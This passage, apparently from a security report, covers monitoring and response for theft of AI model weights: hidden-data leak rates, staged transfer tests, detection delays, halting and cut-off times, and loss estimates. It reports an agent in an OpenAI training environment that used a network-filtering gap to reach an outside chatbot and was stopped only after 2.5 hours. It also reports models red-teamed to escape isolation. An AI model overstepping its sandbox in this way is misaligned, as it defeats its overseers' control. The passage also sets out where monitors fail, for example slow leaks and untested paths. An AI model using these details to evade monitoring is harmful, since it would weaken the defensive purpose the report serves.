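| A 1 TB model | 185 days | about 4 years |

Even checked responses can carry enough hidden data to leak a key. Some of the leaks that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues failed to detect carried a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token and 1 TB of text a day, leaking a 1 TB model would take about 530 days. Leaking a 256-bit key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or 17 responses of 500 tokens each. Cankaya and colleagues think that trying to stop every bit from leaking is probably futile.

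A small secret can also be as valuable to a thief as the weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes a thief who copies an encrypted backup from a separate backup service and then needs only the key from the main systems. The backup is large, but the backup service may have no cap on outgoing data and no prediction of normal traffic. A byte budget on the main systems would not detect the theft of the key because the key is so small.

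The time-to-loss calculation holds only if encrypted backups have the same boundary, read records and outbound limits as the weights. The paper recommends protecting the keys with hardware, and restricting and logging restore operations. If the hardware decrypts data without ever releasing the key, an intruder can't send the key out, even slowly.

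## Testing the monitors and responding to an alarm

The detection delays calculated so far depend on assumptions about noise and correlation, and on the records being complete. An operator can check the delays by staging a transfer and timing how long the monitors take to raise an alarm. The transfer can use random bytes instead of real weights, because a monitor that counts traffic registers both the same way.

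Control SC-7(10) in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration*, requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and to run exfiltration tests at a frequency it chooses. One method in the guidance is to analyse traffic for deviations from the expected volume and type. A UK defence standard, also listed by myctrl.tools, requires suppliers to test their network boundaries at least every 12 months, through both authorised and covert channels.

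A year between tests is too long for a training cluster. If a monitor breaks and nobody notices, only the cap slows a thief until the next test. At the exit described earlier, which has a 10 Mb/s cap, a compressed 250 GB copy of the weights could leave in 5.8 days. The operator should test that exit about every five days, and again after any change to the exit, the monitor or the alarm threshold.

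### Staging a transfer

1. Two people outside the on-call team approve the paths, rates, times and number of bytes. They keep this approval out of the register of authorised transfers, because the monitoring software would otherwise deduct the test bytes and raise no alarm.
2. The testers generate random bytes inside the boundary from a recorded seed, so that they can later confirm exactly what arrived. To test storage, they write a dummy checkpoint of the model's size into the real checkpoint folder, where the usual audit rules apply, and read it from a server that has no reason to load one.
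3. They send the data to a machine that the operator owns, just outside the exit.
4. They repeat the transfer at several rates on each path, over both RDMA and ordinary TCP where the path carries both. They then use all the exits at once to check that the cap limits the total.
5. They record whether and when each monitor reacted, and when a person did.
6. They compare the known number of bytes with every counter on the route, which also exposes errors in units.

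A real thief could use a test as cover, so staff should investigate any bytes beyond the approved number.

The table gives the expected results at the exit used earlier to set alarms, with five-minute samples and noise of 20 Mb/s. These results apply only if the link is fast enough for each test.

| Test rate | Time to send 1 TB | Expected alarm | Data gone by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 20 seconds | Within about 5 minutes | All of it |
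| 10 Gb/s | 13 minutes | Within about 5 minutes | Up to 375 GB |
| 100 Mb/s | 22 hours | After about 10 minutes | 7.5 GB |
| 5 Mb/s | 18.5 days | After 19 hours on average | 43 GB |

The slowest test can stop after three days instead of running for the full 18.5. If no alarm has gone off by then, the detector is almost certainly performing worse than the calculation predicts, and correlated traffic is a likely cause. In three days, the test will have sent only 162 GB of random data.

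The testers should also repeat the fast transfers during checkpoint saves, restarts and weight updates, when legitimate traffic is heaviest.

### What a useful result contains

A useful test report gives the detection delay and the amount of data gone by then for each path and rate. It includes the number of false alarms a month at the same threshold, because a monitor that raises an alarm every hour would detect every transfer. It also lists the paths that nobody tested or that no monitor covers, and this list may matter most because a thief needs only one such path.

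A monitor that catches ten test transfers out of ten could still have a true miss rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 catches without a miss. Three-day tests of slow theft can't practically be repeated that often, as short tests of fast theft can, so the evidence on slow theft will remain weaker.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company contains its models during research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), teams of OpenAI's own models try to escape their isolated environments or reach the internet, and the company doesn't claim that escape is impossible. These tests run continually and look for unlisted routes, whereas a random-byte transfer checks whether a known route is monitored. An operator needs both kinds of test, and should add any route the models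 find to the list for bulk tests.

### Bytes lost during the response

Once a theft is under way, the loss depends on how long the operator takes to stop it:

**bytes lost = rate × (detection delay + decision time + cut-off time)**

The next table assumes that a person takes five minutes to decide and the cut-off takes 30 seconds. The monitor takes 30 seconds to detect the two faster transfers. For the 10 Mb/s transfer, the table uses the CUSUM from the noisy exit, which would take about seven hours to detect it.

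| Rate | Time for 1 TB | Lost with a human decision | Lost with automatic cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 20 seconds | The whole model | The whole model |
| 10 Gb/s | 13 minutes | 450 GB | 75 GB |
| 10 Mb/s | 9.3 days | 31.5 GB | 31.1 GB |

At 400 Gb/s, the copy is complete before the monitor takes a reading, so automatic cut-off doesn't help and the operator needs a lower cap. At 10 Gb/s, automatic cut-off limits the loss to 7.5% of the model, while waiting for staff to respond loses more than a complete compressed copy. At 10 Mb/s, nearly all the loss comes before the alarm. Staff could take an hour to decide and lose only another 4.5 GB, so money is better spent on predicting traffic more accurately than on responding faster.

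The formula also shows which exits need automatic cut-off. Suppose the operator will accept a loss of 25 GB, a tenth of the compressed model. With the delays for fast transfers, a human response takes six minutes in total and keeps the loss within 25 GB at up to about 560 Mb/s. An automatic response takes one minute and works up to 3.3 Gb/s. Any exit that can send faster than 3.3 Gb/s needs a lower cap or a quicker monitor. A cap can also remain in force when the response fails altogether, and Thiergart and colleagues intend this for the weight enclaves in their SL5 draft.

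### How long a real response took

Five minutes may be optimistic. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training environment at OpenAI used a gap in the network filtering to send questions to an outside chatbot (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). An alert followed about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

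The agent was sending questions rather than weights, but the same delays, 162 minutes in all, would let out 122 GB of weights at 100 Mb/s. At 10 Gb/s, a 1 TB copy would finish about a minute after the alert. Most of the 162 minutes went on stopping the run, so a test that ended when the alarm sounded would have missed the main fault. Some tests should continue until the link has closed.

In August, OpenAI had announced a deadline for such decisions. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company halts a flagged process unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The September run continued for five times that long, though the rule may not have covered it yet. Halting by default still suits an exit, because the transfer stops if nobody answers the alarm. But 30 minutes is too long for a fast link, since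 2.25 TB can leave in that time at 10 Gb/s.

### Halting a model and cutting a link

OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop its models, a central system described in its *Control Room*. The system tracks research inference workloads and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. Output also stops if the system goes down. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the halt takes place in the inference infrastructure, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. The delay occurs because servers briefly store the result of a permission check, and OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

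This halt stops a model from producing more tokens. It would end a theft that hides weights in the model's answers, or one in which an agent has to direct each step. It would not necessarily end a file copy that the agent has already started, because an ordinary program, a network card or a storage gateway can finish the transfer without more tokens from the model. To stop the copy, the operator has to close a port, remove a route or revoke access to the storage.

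The 35 seconds also covers only the last term in the formula. A 400 Gb/s port can send 1.75 TB in that time, in addition to whatever it sent during detection and the decision.

A network cut-off needs its own timed test because, for example, a new firewall rule may leave existing connections open. The cut-off command should travel by a route that the intruder is unlikely to control and that the cut-off won't disconnect. If the network copied Control Room's behaviour during a failure, it would close an exit whenever that exit's monitor stopped reporting. That is reasonable for an exit that carries logs but expensive for one that serves customers.

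### What a false stop costs

A false alarm can cost almost nothing or thousands of GPU-hours, depending on what the operator stops.

| Response | What a thief can still do | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Close an exit that carries only logs | Use another exit | Logs wait in a buffer, about 100 MB an hour at Lablup's volume |
| Slow a service exit to a lower cap | Send data at the lower rate | Slow or delayed answers for customers |
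| Freeze reads from the checkpoint store | Send copies made earlier, or weights from GPU memory | Nothing for most running jobs, until one has to restart |
| Isolate one training server | Use other servers | Usually a restart, because the job needs every server at each step |
| Halt the whole job | Send copies already outside the job | Lost work, a restart and idle GPUs |

A short freeze on reads causes little disruption. A job interrupted as often as Meta's has about a 30% chance in a given hour of needing a restart, which requires reading a checkpoint. The freeze should still allow writes so that the job can keep saving checkpoints.

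Halting a job wastes the work done since the last checkpoint, which on average is half the interval between saves. On Lablup's cluster, that would be about 67 minutes, and loading took another 33 minutes on average. A false halt would waste about 800 GPU-hours across the 480 GPUs in training. With a checkpoint every ten minutes and the same loading time, a job on 16,384 GPUs would lose about 10,400 GPU-hours, or $21,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. Both figures assume that the first restart works, but on Lablup's cluster it often failed.

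A long investigation loses far more GPU time than the restart. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. A cluster of 16,384 GPUs left idle for 11 days would lose 4.3 million GPU-hours.

To avoid much of the lost work, the operator can first block outbound traffic from the cluster, then let the job save a checkpoint before it stops. A save took about 18 seconds in the main phase of Upstage's run. Staff should keep the previous checkpoint too, in case the intruder has tampered with the new one.

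Because these responses differ in how much they disrupt work, they justify different alarm thresholds. If closing the log exit disrupts almost nothing, the operator can set a threshold there that produces one false alarm a day, which cuts the expected loss in a 5 Mb/s theft from 43 GB to 10 GB. One false halt a day would waste 2.6% of the large cluster's computing time, and an intruder could trigger halts deliberately. A halt should therefore require agreement between separate measurements, such as excess traffic at an exit and an unexplained read from the checkpoint store.

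Slowing traffic automatically is a useful compromise on a busy exit. Suppose the operator's software cuts a 10 Gb/s exit to 100 Mb/s one minute after a theft begins, and a person then takes five minutes to decide how to respond. The thief can take 75 GB in the first minute, but less than 4 GB in the next five, instead of 375 GB at full speed.

### Evidence to save first

Some of the best evidence, such as UFM's 30-second readings and VAST's audit records, disappears quickly by default. The alarm should therefore trigger an automatic copy of the following to a separate security system:

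- counter readings from both ends of the affected cables, with each device's clock error
- flow records and packet samples
- audit records from the checkpoint store
- the register, the scheduler's lists and their edit histories
- the configurations of the switches and of any device that enforces the cap

Restarting a suspect server erases its memory, which may hold the intruder's program or the key that encrypted the stolen data. If spare servers are available, staff can resume training on them and leave the suspect machine isolated with its power on. They should record a checksum for each copied file so they can later show that nobody has changed it.

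### Estimating what was taken

The calculation starts from the residual at the exits. The last time the CUSUM running total was zero is a reasonable first estimate of when the theft began. Suppose the residual since then adds up to 43 GB over 227 five-minute samples at the noisy exit. If the samples are independent, random error gives a 95% range of about 21 to 65 GB. If neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.5, the range widens to roughly 5 to 81 GB.

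Investigators should plan for the upper estimate and allow for compression. At fourfold compression, 65 GB could hold 260 GB of weights, about a quarter of a 1 TB model. If the model is a mixture of experts, that portion may already be dangerous. Any gap left by a counter reset raises the upper estimate.

The checkpoint store's records can show which files the intruder read. A copy left on another machine may reveal the data's format and compression. Staff have to find and delete any such copy before they reopen the exit. If the records show no matching reads, the weights could have come from GPU memory or an inference replica, or the data may not have been weights at all.

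The operator should replace any keys and passwords that the intruder could reach, however small the estimate. It should then add the upper estimate for the weights to the model version's lifetime total, unless the investigation finds a legitimate cause.
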